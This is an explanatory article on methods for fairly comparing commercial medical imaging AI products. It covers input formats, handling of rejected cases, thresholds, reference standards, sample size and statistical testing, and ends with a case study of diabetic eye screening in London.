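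The way staff operate a machine also affects how well AI reads its images. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven factors, including X-ray exposure, the force that presses the breast flat and the version of the machine, in 28,278 mammograms. It tested the eleven best entries in a research competition and a combination of them, none of which were products. Sensitivity varied by up to 10 percentage points with these factors, and specificity by up to 5. Higher exposure made the combined AI raise more false alarms but had no clear effect on radiologists. More compression made radiologists raise more false alarms but had no clear effect on the combined AI. A hospital therefore can't assume that images that suit its radiologists will also suit its software.

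### Pathology slides, heart tracings and health records

Pathologists increasingly read tissue samples on a screen, from scans of glass slides. Scanner manufacturers have their own file formats, and a product may accept only some of them. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Mulliqi, Blilie and colleagues, 2025) sets out to test a prostate biopsy system that needs a slide in a "supported vendor-specific format". A tester with slides in another format must convert them or leave the product out of the comparison.

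Conversion may leave traces that pathologists cannot see. *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance* (2025) compares slides in a scanner's own format with versions converted to DICOM with some loss of data. People saw no difference at the magnifications used for diagnosis, but AI models could tell the versions apart, possibly by their sharpness. This does not show whether the conversion would change a diagnosis.

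An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a series of voltage measurements, and recorders take different numbers of them per second. Suppose a recorder takes 250 measurements a second from a heart beating 72 times a minute. A product that processes the data as 500 measurements a second will treat ten seconds as five and calculate a heart rate of 144. Many older electrocardiograms exist only on paper, so a tester has to turn the scanned curves back into numbers. A standard printout often shows only two and a half seconds of each lead (the view from one set of electrodes), so a product that needs ten seconds from all twelve leads cannot run properly on it.

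Health records differ in their units and codes. Laboratories in the United States report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre, while British ones use micromoles per litre. A healthy value of 1 in the American unit is about 88 in the British one, so a product that reads the British number as American could wrongly indicate severe kidney failure. Hospitals also use different codes for the same diagnosis, and a product cannot use a diagnosis if it does not recognise the code.

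Missing values are harder to handle fairly than wrong units. Doctors order a lactate test mainly when they are worried about a patient, so a missing result is informative. One product may use that information, while another fills the gap with an average. If a tester fills all the gaps beforehand, the first product loses information it would normally use, and the second no longer has to fill the gaps itself.

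The times recorded in a test file can give a product information it would not have in practice. A blood sample taken at 8:00 may produce a result at 9:30. If the test file lists the result under 8:00, a product that predicts sepsis seems to raise the alarm an hour and a half earlier than it could have on the ward.

### Identical files or recommended inputs?

In a head-to-head comparison, the tester can give every product identical files or give each product the input its maker recommends. Both methods are reasonable, but they can produce different winners.

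Testing products on identical files shows a hospital which one works best on the files it already has. Codlin and colleagues gave every product the same DICOM files. Fajtl and colleagues used JPEGs in London because the screening programme's database stored the photographs that way. A product that did badly on those JPEGs might do well elsewhere, but that would be of little use to a programme with over a million of them.

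Testing each product on the inputs its maker recommends shows how accurate it can be when a hospital installs it as intended. This is the better test for a hospital that has the original files or is willing to change how it stores images.

In a hypothetical comparison, the developer of product A trained it on 8-bit JPEGs, and the developer of product B used full-quality DICOM files. On JPEGs, A has a sensitivity of 85% and B 80%. Given the original DICOM files, A reduces them to 8 bits and still reaches 85%, but B reaches 90%. Assuming equal specificity, a hospital with only JPEGs should prefer A, and one with the originals should prefer B. A published table with only one sensitivity figure per product would mislead one of these hospitals.

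Converting all files to a common format can bias a comparison. The tester has to choose an image size, a level of compression and a rule for contrast, and those choices may match what one developer used in training. Wollek and colleagues note that public chest X-ray collections commonly have a reduced bit depth. Converting a hospital's files in the same way could favour products trained on such collections over those trained on originals.

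Testing each product on its recommended inputs can give one product more information than another. ProFound AI 3.1 cannot use a woman's earlier mammograms, so a rival that can use them might perform better because of the extra images. That would be a real advantage in a clinic that keeps earlier mammograms, but it would not help with women attending for the first time. A company could also avoid difficult patients by recommending only sharp images from recent machines. The tester can prevent this by testing every product on the same patients, even if the products receive different files.

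With enough time and money, the best solution is to run both tests on the same patients and publish both results. If only one test is possible, it should use the files the hospital would send to the product after buying it.

### Patients for whom the product returns no result

Strict input requirements leave some cases unprocessed, and how those cases are counted can decide a comparison. Suppose a test includes 50 patients with a disease. A product returns no result for 10 of them and finds the disease in 38 of the other 40. Its sensitivity is 95% if the unprocessed cases are excluded and 76% if they are counted as missed.

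| What happens to the ten patients | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The tester drops them | 38 ÷ 40 | 95% |
| They count as missed | 38 ÷ 50 | 76% |
| A doctor reviews them and finds the disease in all ten | 48 ÷ 50 | 96% |

A rival product that processes all 50 patients and finds 44 has a sensitivity of 88%. That is lower than the first product's sensitivity if the tester excludes the ten patients the first product did not process, much higher if the tester counts them as missed, and lower if a doctor reviews them.

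The 96% sensitivity depends on doctors reviewing every patient the product rejects and missing no cases. If the test also includes 950 healthy patients and the product rejects a fifth of those too, doctors must review 200 people. If they find the disease in only eight of the ten rejected patients who have it, the sensitivity is 92%.

The right rule depends on what the hospital would do with a rejected image. If software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, a rejected X-ray keeps its original place, and it makes sense to count that patient as missed. In breast screening with two readers, a second person can read the rejected image instead of the software. Fajtl and colleagues planned to count ungradable photographs and technical failures as positive, because a screening programme can't safely send such patients home. In the example above, that rule also gives a sensitivity of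 96%, but the 190 rejected healthy patients become false alarms, so the specificity cannot exceed 80%.

Dropping the patients is the hardest rule to defend, but it is easy to do without noticing. Blum and colleagues excluded 4,256 examinations from a Swiss site because its machine was incompatible with the product until September 2023. They excluded another 485 that the software could not process because of other technical problems or incomplete images. Until that September, the product could not have found a single cancer at the incompatible site, but the overall sensitivity of 83.8% leaves those women out. (A Dutch comparison of products for tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, also had examinations that some products did not process.)

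Kelly and colleagues did count the extra human readings needed when Google's system could not process a woman's images. In their simulation, the system replaced the second of two human readers, but two people still read the images it could not process. Human readings, not counting those used to settle disagreements, fell by 46.4%, from 249,916 to 133,943. They would have fallen by 50% if the system had processed every examination. The difference implies that about 9,000 examinations, 7% of the total, still needed a second human reader.

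A fair report should state how many patients with and without the disease each product rejected, and why. Readers can then apply the rule that matches their hospital.

### What DICOM, FHIR and IHE standardise

Common standards could remove some of these differences, but existing ones mainly help computers exchange files and do much less to make the contents comparable.

DICOM, which dates from 1985, specifies how to store and send medical images and their associated information. FHIR, a newer standard for exchanging health records, does the same for items such as orders, laboratory results and reports. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* (2026) describes how FHIR can link a scan to the doctor's request and to the final report.

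Data that follows the DICOM or FHIR standard can still vary considerably. Two mammograms can be valid DICOM files and still differ in dose, sharpness and contrast, as a British audit found. FHIR can attach a unit to a laboratory value, but it does not make every hospital use the same unit, order the same tests or fill in every field.

IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) writes detailed instructions, called profiles, for using such standards together. Its *AI Results* profile defines the basic types of result a product outputs, how to encode them in DICOM, how to send them and the minimum an image viewer must be able to display. If every product followed it, a tester could collect all the outputs with one program, but the profile would not put the products' scores on a common scale.

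The input side is less developed. At a test event in Trieste in 2024, nine organisations tried to connect eight systems. One need they identified was a way for systems to exchange information about which DICOM objects an AI product requires (Kämmerer, 2025). Without it, somebody has to read each product's manual and write the rules for selecting images by hand. The companies in the London study had no common interface either.

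Much of this work is still provisional. Revision 1.2 of IHE's *AI Results (AIR)* profile (2022) was a version for trial implementation. In June 2025, IHE (2025) published another trial profile, this one for recording whether clinicians agree with an AI result. Those records could eventually give testers checked cases from daily practice. IHE's *Imaging Diagnostic Report* (2025), a FHIR format for radiology reports, was a draft in September 2025 and carried a warning against production use. By March 2026, the profiles presented in *IHE AI Profiles for Radiology and Integration into Radiology Reports* (Kämmerer, 2026) covered workflow, results, clinicians' assessments and reporting.

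*Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, a review from May 2026, found that the connections between AI products and hospital systems still varied between institutions, partly because of proprietary standards and differing interfaces. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, reports that not all image viewers support structured AI results in DICOM. Some still rely on proprietary overlays or on secondary captures, which are essentially pictures of the result. A radiologist can read a measurement in such a picture, but a tester has to extract the numbers before scoring thousands of them.

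## Scoring the outputs: thresholds, correct answers and numbers of patients

Running every product on the same patients produces thousands of scores and labels. To rank the products, the tester must make four decisions that can change which one comes first: which scores count as positive, which labels answer the clinical question, what the correct answers are, and how large a difference between products must be to count as more than chance.

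### Why raw scores cannot be compared

Each company chooses the scale of its own scores. The Vietnamese tuberculosis test shows how far these scales can differ. Codlin and colleagues had X-rays of 1,032 people, 133 of whom had a positive sputum test. Two clinicians read the same X-rays. An expert with more than 30 years of experience flagged 95.5% of the people with tuberculosis, and a colleague with five years of experience flagged 82.0%. The researchers then found the threshold at which each of the twelve products matched each clinician's sensitivity. These are the results for the seven best products:

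| Product | AUC | Threshold for 95.5% sensitivity | Specificity there | Threshold for 82.0% sensitivity | Specificity there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qure.ai qXR v3 | 0.82 | 44.1 | 48.7% | 76.5 | 65.9% |
| Delft Imaging CAD4TB v7 | 0.82 | 46.7 | 45.3% | 64.7 | 65.6% |
| Lunit INSIGHT CXR v3.1.0.0 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 38.7% | 20.7 | 65.1% |
| DeepTek Genki v2 | 0.78 | 31.1 | 46.3% | 55.7 | 63.2% |
| JF Healthcare JF CXR-1 v3.0 | 0.77 | 83.4 | 41.0% | 98.3 | 57.8% |
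| Infervision InferRead DR Chest v1.0.0.0 | 0.76 | 53.8 | 26.5% | 77.4 | 57.0% |
| Oxipit ChestEye v1 | 0.73 | 15.4 | 40.8% | 23.8 | 50.9% |
| Clinician with that sensitivity | – | – | 42.2% | – | 57.1% |

A score of 50 was a much stronger sign of tuberculosis from Lunit's product than from JF Healthcare's. If a tester had used 50 as the threshold for both, JF Healthcare's product would have missed at most 6 of the 133 people with tuberculosis, because it missed only 6 at the higher threshold of 83.4. Lunit's would have missed at least 24, because it missed that many at the lower threshold of 20.7. Lunit's product would have looked far less sensitive, although it raised fewer false alarms than JF Healthcare's when each product's threshold was set to catch 82.0% of the cases.

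The study is too old to guide a purchase. It appeared in December 2021, and by the time of the Sheffield comparison Qure.ai's product had reached version 4.1 and Oxipit's version 2.6. The researchers also ran only three of the twelve products themselves (Qure.ai's, Delft Imaging's and DeepTek's). The other companies downloaded the X-rays and sent back scores. Codlin and colleagues could not rule out that a company had its own radiologists read the images and adjusted the scores, though they thought this unlikely.

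### Choosing a threshold

A tester can keep each product's default threshold, set all products to the same sensitivity, compare their AUCs, or calculate the net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms.

| Method | What the tester fixes | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | The setting each company ships | Which product to buy and use as delivered |
| Matched sensitivity | The share of patients every product must catch | Which product causes the fewest false alarms at that standard |
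| AUC | Nothing | Which products are worth testing further at a practical threshold |
| Net benefit | How many false alarms one more correct flag is worth | Whether to use a product at all, and at which threshold |

Default thresholds are sometimes the only option. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two products from unnamed vendors, A and B, at their default settings, because probability scores and adjustable thresholds were not available for both. A found 139 of 195 visible lung nodules and raised 146 false alarms, while B found 98 and raised 92. These figures are useful to a hospital that will use the products as delivered, but they do not show whether A is better at recognising nodules or its maker set it to flag more readily. With a lower threshold, B might have found the same nodules as A and raised the same number of false alarms.

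Matching the sensitivity answers that question, but the ranking then depends on which sensitivity the tester chooses. In the Vietnamese test, Lunit's product had the sixth-best specificity at the expert's sensitivity and the third-best at the less experienced clinician's. Oxipit's product had a clearly higher specificity than Infervision's at the higher sensitivity (40.8% against 26.5%), but a lower one at the lower sensitivity. A programme that sends vans into villages to find as many cases as possible should compare specificities at the higher sensitivity, while one that can afford few sputum tests may care more about those at the lower sensitivity.

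A threshold for a very high sensitivity also depends on very few patients. Catching 127 of 133 people means setting the threshold at the 127th-highest score among them, so a few unusual X-rays can change it a lot. Codlin and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same people they used to measure specificity. The same thresholds could produce a different sensitivity in another city. A hospital should therefore choose the threshold on one group of its own patients and check it on another.

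Experts disagree somewhat about the AUC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends it. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, consider it less useful for screening, where the decision is whether to recall someone and a missed disease and a false alarm do different amounts of harm. Their objection is the better guide for a buyer. For example, Infervision's product had a higher AUC than Oxipit's, but at the expert's sensitivity it raised 661 false alarms and Oxipit's raised 532. The AUC is still a good first filter, since a product with an AUC near 0.5 will not be useful at any threshold. Two of the twelve products in Vietnam, from SemanticMD and Dr CADx, had AUCs of 0.53 and 0.50.

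### Net benefit

None of the other three methods takes account of how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Net benefit does. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (p ÷ (1 − p))

Here n is the number of patients, and p is the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. If missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary procedure, p is 1 ÷ (4 + 1), or 0.2, as *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* explains. The last term of the formula is then 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter, so four false alarms cancel out one correct flag.

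Suppose a tuberculosis programme is willing to do 20 unnecessary sputum tests to find one more person with the disease. The figure of 20 is invented, but the counts come from the Vietnamese test at the expert's sensitivity.

| Strategy | People with tuberculosis found | Unnecessary tests | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test everybody, without software | 133 | 899 | (133 − 899 ÷ 20) ÷ 1,032 = 0.085 |
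| Test those whom Qure.ai's product flags | 127 | 461 | (127 − 461 ÷ 20) ÷ 1,032 = 0.101 |
| Test those whom COTO's product flags | 127 | 842 | (127 − 842 ÷ 20) ÷ 1,032 = 0.082 |

The programme would do worse with COTO's software than with no software. Missing six people counts as much as 120 unnecessary tests, so a product has to spare more than 120 healthy people a test to be worth using. Qure.ai's spared 438, while COTO's spared only 57. The products of EPCON, SemanticMD and Dr CADx also fell short of 120. A table of sensitivities and specificities would not have made it obvious that these four products were worse than no software.

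Net benefit can also show which product is better at default thresholds. Vendor A's product found 41 more nodules than B's and raised 54 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed nodule is more than 1.3 times as bad as a false alarm (54 ÷ 41). Most doctors would probably agree that it is. For pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, B found 17 of 20 cases and A found 12, but B raised 383 false alarms against A's 20. With five more cases found and 363 more false alarms, B is better only if a missed case is more than about 73 times as bad as a false alarm.

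The better choice depends on prevalence. Nodules were present in 15% of the cases in that test, because every patient had also had a CT scan. At a prevalence of 1.4%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, a missed nodule would have to be about 16 times as bad as a false alarm for A to be the better choice.

People disagree about how bad a missed nodule is, and a tester should not decide it for every hospital. The tester can instead plot a decision curve, which shows the net benefit over a range of values of p, alongside the results of acting on everybody and on nobody. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models* recommends reporting this curve together with the AUC. If a report gives the counts of true and false positives at several thresholds, readers can also calculate the net benefit with their own value of p.

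### Turning different labels into one answer

Products for the same task may report different kinds of finding. One reports a "nodule", another an "opacity" (any area that looks whiter than it should), and a third "suspected cancer". In the Sheffield comparison, all seven products had an output that the researchers could treat as a tumour finding, but only two classified X-rays as suspicious for cancer. The tester therefore has to write a rule that converts each product's labels into a yes or no for each patient.

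A narrow rule might accept only "nodule" and "mass" as correct, which penalises a product that finds the tumour but gives it another name. AuntMinnie reproduces examples from Sheffield in which one product outlined the area of a tumour but labelled it as a collapsed part of the lung, and a product labelled a patient's nodules as an infection. Whether such a result should count as correct depends on how the hospital will use it. A radiologist who sees the outline may recognise the tumour, but if the hospital's computer automatically books a CT scan for every "nodule", a patient with the wrong label gets no scan.

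A broad rule counts any finding that could be a sign of cancer as a positive result. *Prevalence of AI findings on Chest X-ray in patients with lung cancer* reports that single findings had limited sensitivity for lung cancer, and that combinations of findings detected significantly more cancers but required hospitals to prioritise a larger share of X-rays. If the tester uses a broad rule for one product and a narrow rule for another, the first product will seem more sensitive even if the two are equally good.

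Testers can also merge labels until the products match, as researchers did in the study of vendors A and B. A had separate labels for fluid in the lung tissue and for collapsed lung, and B did not. The researchers combined these with opacity and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material) into one category, "airspace disease". The sensitivities were 63% for A and 65% for B, a difference that could be due to chance. But the category contains diseases that need different treatment, and the researchers warn that merging them may have hidden real differences. The combined figure is of little use to a hospital that mainly wants to detect fluid in the lungs.

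The tester must also decide whether to count patients or findings. In the same study, the two products were about equal for airspace disease when the researchers counted each abnormality. When they counted patients, A had the higher sensitivity (79.6% against 74.9%) and B the higher specificity (93.7% against 89.3%). Counting patients suits a decision about who gets a scan, but it credits a product that marks a harmless rib shadow in a patient who has a tumour elsewhere. Counting findings avoids this, but somebody has to check the location of every mark. According to Hall, the Sheffield researchers acknowledged that they had not done a quantitative analysis of this kind.

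Testers can favour a product under any of these rules, even unconsciously. They should fix the list of labels they count for each product before they see any results, ask each company whether its labels have been translated reasonably, and publish the full list.

### Who decides the correct answer

For some diseases, the only reference standard is human judgement. In the London eye-screening study, up to three trained graders assessed each patient's photographs, and Fajtl and colleagues used the final grade for the worse eye. Comparing a product with that grade shows how well it would fit into the existing service, but the product cannot appear better than the graders, because any disease it correctly spots that they overlooked counts as a false alarm.

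A panel of experts makes fewer mistakes than one reader but costs more. Where no objective test exists, Chalkidou and colleagues prefer a panel, and they want testers to report how often its members disagreed. They also advise against removing the patients on whom the experts disagreed, because those are often the hardest cases and a test without them would make every product look better than it is.

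Laboratory tests also make errors, although they seem more objective. The sputum test used in the Vietnam study can miss tuberculosis when the sample contains few bacteria. Codlin and colleagues cite reviews that put its sensitivity at 88% in such patients, and some screening programmes found only 57%. If the test caught 88% of all cases, about 151 people in the study had tuberculosis rather than 133. If it caught 57%, about 233 did, and the researchers counted 100 ill people as healthy. The test can also stay positive for months after successful treatment, and a third of the participants had had tuberculosis before.

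Codlin and colleagues argue that such errors affect the clinicians and the products equally, so the comparison remains fair. This is only partly convincing, because a product that is unusually good at recognising early disease, when sputum contains few bacteria, would have more of its correct detections counted as false alarms than other products would.

For cancer, the tester can wait and see who receives a diagnosis. Doctors cannot justify a biopsy for everybody with a normal scan, so breast screening studies use biopsies for women with suspicious results and years of follow-up for the others. Chalkidou and colleagues note that this reduces the bias but does not remove it. Follow-up can also be too short. In Sheffield, the X-rays dated from July 2020 to February 2021 and the cancer records ended in August 2021. If doctors diagnosed a slow-growing tumour that autumn, the patient would have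 counted as healthy.

The Sheffield researchers scored the same outputs against two reference standards. They could calculate an AUC from the scores of six products, which makes fifteen possible pairs.

| Reference standard | AUCs of the six products | Pairs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed lung cancer, visible on the X-ray | 0.80 to 0.94 | 9 of 15 |
| Tumour in the radiologist's report | 0.81 to 0.88 | 4 of 15 |

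Someone who saw only the second row could conclude that the products were fairly similar. The radiologists' reports had mentioned a tumour in about 43 of the 72 patients with a visible, confirmed cancer. If a product had flagged the other 29, the second standard would have counted them as false alarms. Mistakes in the reference standard tend to bring the best products' scores closer to the rest, because even a perfect product is marked wrong when the reference answer is wrong. The confirmed cancers are the better standard for choosing a product that should find what radiologists miss, though somebody decided afterwards which of them were visible.

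The choice of correct answer does not always matter much. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* scored one product on 5,722 X-rays from a British centre. Its sensitivity was 54.5% for nodules in the radiologists' reports and 60.9% for diagnosed cancers, and its specificity was about 83% in both cases. The margins of error on the two sensitivities overlap widely.

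The correct answers also depend on whether the experts who mark the X-rays have seen the patients' CT scans. Someone who has seen the CT can often find a faint shadow on the X-ray that would otherwise go unnoticed. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which one algorithm had a sensitivity of 69.6% when the experts used CT to mark the X-rays and 82.7% when they used the X-rays alone, so a company could truthfully quote either number.

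### Choosing the test patients

The simplest fair sample is every patient seen in a certain period. Such a consecutive sample has the right prevalence and the right mix of easy and difficult cases, but it contains few patients with a rare disease. At Sheffield's prevalence of 1.4%, a test with 200 visible lung cancers would need more than 14,000 patients.

Testers therefore often enrich the sample with patients who have the disease. If they pick textbook tumours and perfectly healthy volunteers, every product will look excellent. As a compromise, Chalkidou and colleagues recommend taking all the patients with the disease from a consecutive series and a random selection of those without it.

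The ratio of cases to controls matters less than how the tester selects them. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* varied the number of control X-rays from one to three per case, and the AUC, sensitivity and specificity hardly changed. In Vietnam, by contrast, the way researchers selected people without tuberculosis clearly affected the results. They needed a sputum result for everyone, but the screening programme normally asked only people with an abnormal X-ray for sputum. Their initial set therefore had 995 people without tuberculosis whose X-rays a radiologist had called abnormal, and only 65 whose X-rays the radiologist had called normal. Qure.ai's product had a specificity of 48.7% on this set, but it would probably flag far fewer than half of all healthy people in Ho Chi Minh City.

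Enrichment distorts the positive predictive value and net benefit, even if the selection is random. At Sheffield's prevalence, the imaginary product in the earlier example made 112 correct flags and 986 false alarms among 10,000 patients. If the tester keeps all 140 cancer patients but only every tenth healthy person, the false alarms drop to about 99, and the share of flags that are correct rises from 10% to 53%. The tester can fix this by counting each healthy person in the sample ten times. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calls for this kind of correction.

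The effect of enrichment is hard to see from comparisons of published studies. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* lists AUCs from 0.84 to 0.95 for five enriched samples and from 0.80 to 0.93 for nine population samples. But the studies tested different software on different women, so the small difference between these ranges could have other causes.

A product can do well overall but poorly in a particular group. For fluid around the lungs, vendors A and B both had an accuracy (the share of all answers that were correct) of 85%. B was more accurate on standard X-rays, at 89.6% against 86.8%. A was more accurate on X-rays from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand, at 78.0% against 66.8%, because B's sensitivity fell from 72.3% to 44.7%. An intensive care unit should therefore prefer A, while an outpatient clinic in the same hospital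 should prefer B.

Previous tuberculosis had a similar effect in Vietnam. Six of the seven best products had a significantly lower AUC in people who had had the disease before, probably because old scars look like active tuberculosis. JF Healthcare's AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.66 and Qure.ai's from 0.86 to 0.73. Qure.ai's product did as well as Lunit's and slightly better than Delft Imaging's in people with no history of tuberculosis, but worse than both in people who had had it.

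These results are of little value if a product was trained on the test patients. Using only recent examinations does not fully prevent this in screening, because the same people return every year or two and a developer may have trained on their earlier images. The London study avoided this risk, since Fajtl and colleagues state that no company had used data from their centre to develop an eye-screening product. Codlin and colleagues gave all twelve companies the clinical data and sputum results after the test so that they could improve their software. This may have encouraged companies to take part, but those 1,032 X-rays can no longer be used for a fair test of the companies' later versions.

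### How many patients are enough

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many patients in the test have the disease. Including more healthy people doesn't improve it. Fajtl and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals before they began. Such an interval is roughly the range of true values that fit the result.

| Sensitivity in the test | 100 patients with the disease | 300 patients | 600 patients |
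|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.4% to 95.1% | 86.0% to 93.2% | 87.3% to 92.3% |
| 94% | 87.4% to 97.8% | 90.7% to 96.4% | 91.8% to 95.8% |
| 98% | 93.0% to 99.8% | 95.7% to 99.3% | 96.5% to 99.0% |

In a test on 100 patients, a product with a measured sensitivity of 90% could have a true sensitivity anywhere from 83% to 95%. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many patients.

The London team wanted to know whether products work equally well for different ethnic groups. The most serious form of diabetic eye disease occurs in 0.5% to 1% of screening visits, and Black patients were the smallest of the three main groups. The researchers expected 100,000 visits to include only 100 to 150 such cases among Black patients, which would have made the estimates less certain for them than for white and South Asian patients. They doubled the target to 200,000 visits and obtained 397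 cases among Black patients, 700 among white patients and 710 among South Asian patients.

Chalkidou and colleagues report that only two of 171 papers in earlier reviews of AI for medical images had calculated how many patients they needed. The Sheffield comparison had more than 5,000 patients, but only 72 had a visible cancer, so its highest sensitivity, 77.8%, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 86%. That interval is narrow enough to distinguish the best product from the worst, which scored 20.8%, but one that scored 70% could easily be just as good as the best.

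### Testing whether one product is better

Confidence intervals for separate products are a poor way to compare them, because all the products read the same patients. A paired test uses this fact. Suppose two products each examine 200 people with cancer:

| | B finds the cancer | B misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the cancer | 120 | 30 |
| A misses it | 15 | 35 |

A finds 150 cancers, a sensitivity of 75%, and B finds 135, or 67.5%. Their confidence intervals overlap. If the tester treated the results as coming from two separate groups of 200 patients, the p-value would be about 0.10. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the products were equally good, and researchers conventionally call a result significant below 0.05.)

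But the 120 cancers that both products found and the 35 that both missed cannot show which is better. McNemar's test looks only at the 45 patients on whom they disagreed. If the products were equally sensitive, each should win about half of these. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

(30 − 15)² ÷ (30 + 15) = 225 ÷ 45 = 5.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.025. An exact version of the test, which is better for small numbers, gives 0.036. With half as many patients and the same proportions, the statistic would be 2.5 and the p-value about 0.11, so the same advantage could be due to chance.

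The comparison of vendors A and B shows that a small group of patients can prove little. B found five more of the 20 cases of pneumothorax than A, but the difference did not reach the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (exact test, p = 0.063). That p-value is possible only if A found no case that B missed, so even a completely one-sided difference of five cases was not enough.

McNemar's test also works for specificity, using the patients without the disease. It does not work for positive predictive value, because the two products flag different patients, so the study used a regression method instead. The test also assumes that cases are independent. If one patient has six broken ribs, a product that misses one may miss them all, so the tester should count patients rather than fractures, or correct for the grouping of fractures within patients.

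Comparing more products also increases the chance of a false positive. Seven products form 21 pairs, and twelve form 66. If all twelve were equally good, a tester who compared every pair at the 0.05 level would still expect about three significant differences by chance, and a company could cite one of them in an advertisement.

The usual remedy is to require smaller p-values. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 21 pairs a p-value must be below 0.0024, and the result of 0.025 in the example would no longer be significant. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 21, the next with 0.05 ÷ 20 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. The study of vendors A and B made 20 main comparisons. B's higher specificity for fractures had a p-value of 0.035 and was not significant after either correction, but A's higher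 sensitivity for fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs remained significant after both.

Sheffield's differences are too numerous to be due to chance. AuntMinnie reports significant differences in 39 of 44 pairwise comparisons. Chance alone would produce about two at the 0.05 level.

Products may differ even when a test finds no significant difference, because the test may have been too small to detect one. To show that a cheaper product is as good as an expensive one, the tester must decide in advance how much worse it may be, for example three percentage points of sensitivity, and include enough patients to rule out a larger gap. That usually takes many more patients than detecting a large difference. For most tests, publishing groups of products that the data cannot separate would be more honest than ranking them from first to last.

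## Diabetic eye screening: running companies' software inside a hospital

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms at first but can lead to blindness. The United Kingdom therefore invites everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over to have their retinas photographed every one or two years. A trained primary grader looks at each set of photographs, a second grader checks those that show damage or are hard to read, and a third settles disagreements.

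Most of the people screened have no retinopathy, so software that could safely rule them out would save a lot of work. Many companies sell such software. Two teams have now compared several products on the same patients and published the results by name, whereas an earlier American study withheld the names.

### An American comparison without names

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 American veterans. The photographs came from routine screening in the Puget Sound area and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018, and the study kept all of them regardless of quality. Sensitivity for referable retinopathy, meaning disease serious enough for a specialist to look at, ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%.

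*Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* (Cleland, Tufail and colleagues, 2025) reports that these results were worse than the companies' own. The companies had asked the researchers not to identify which results were theirs. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* lists the five companies (Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI) but doesn't match them to their results.

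The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers and the NHS on screening. Its evidence review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), found that one of the seven American systems was at least as good as human graders in both sensitivity and specificity. The system was known only as "G", so a clinic that wanted to buy it could not find out which product it was.

Researchers in London told companies from the start that they would publish each company's results by name. Eyenuk, Retmarker and the maker of OphtAI took part again. Airdoc and Retina-AI Health were invited but did not take part.

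### From the invitation to a working installation

The photographs came from the North East London screening programme, whose patients were 39% South Asian, 32% white and 17% Black. Fajtl and colleagues first had to find the products, because no open database lists those with a CE mark. They sent the first 22 invitations in May 2022 and eventually invited 25 companies. The team sent every company the same emails and shared its answers to each company's questions with all the others. Eight companies took part, and some of the rest withdrew because they doubted their software would do well.

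Each product then went through the same steps:

1. The company signed a non-disclosure agreement. It could use the sample images only to test its software and had to delete them afterwards.
2. The researchers sent it 6,268 sample images from 1,000 old visits, without the human grades. The set included blurred photographs and images that did not show a retina at all, since a screening programme's files contain those too. None came from patients in the main test.
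3. The company packed its software in a container that could read its instructions from a CSV file (a plain text table) and write its results to another.
4. The researchers ran the container on the hospital's server and reported any faults, which the company had to fix.
5. The researchers and the company compared their outputs for the sample images. If these differed, the company had to supply a corrected version.
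6. Once the company had confirmed that the installation was correct, the product joined the queue for the main test.

The fifth step protects both sides. Once a company has confirmed that its software gave the same answers on the hospital's server as on its own, it cannot easily blame a poor result on a faulty installation.

The main test covered 202,886 visits from 2021 and 2022, with about 1.2 million images, enough to measure the rarest severe disease with similar precision in each main ethnic group. The software ran in a trusted research environment, a secured computer system in which researchers can analyse data but not take it out. The human grades, which served as the correct answers, were stored separately, and neither the companies nor their software had access to them. Analysts later matched the grades to the software's outputs by code number.

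The preparations took far longer than the computing:

| Stage | Fastest product | Slowest product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company prepares the software | 48 days | 269 days | 121 days |
| Both sides install and check it | 8 days | 218 days | 101 days |
| Whole period from invitation to verified installation | 96 days | 460 days | – |
| Software processes all the visits | 13.5 hours | 105 days | – |

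Fajtl and colleagues give several reasons for the delays. The products had no common interface, so each company had to write a special solution. NHS data rules required the software to run offline, and products built for the cloud needed repeated fixes. The hospital's security rules also slowed the researchers by restricting file transfers. Contrary to expectations, images below some companies' stated minimum size caused no apparent trouble.

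The researchers think a cloud-hosted research environment would have avoided many of these difficulties. But it would mean moving patients' photographs out of the hospital, which some hospitals would refuse to do.

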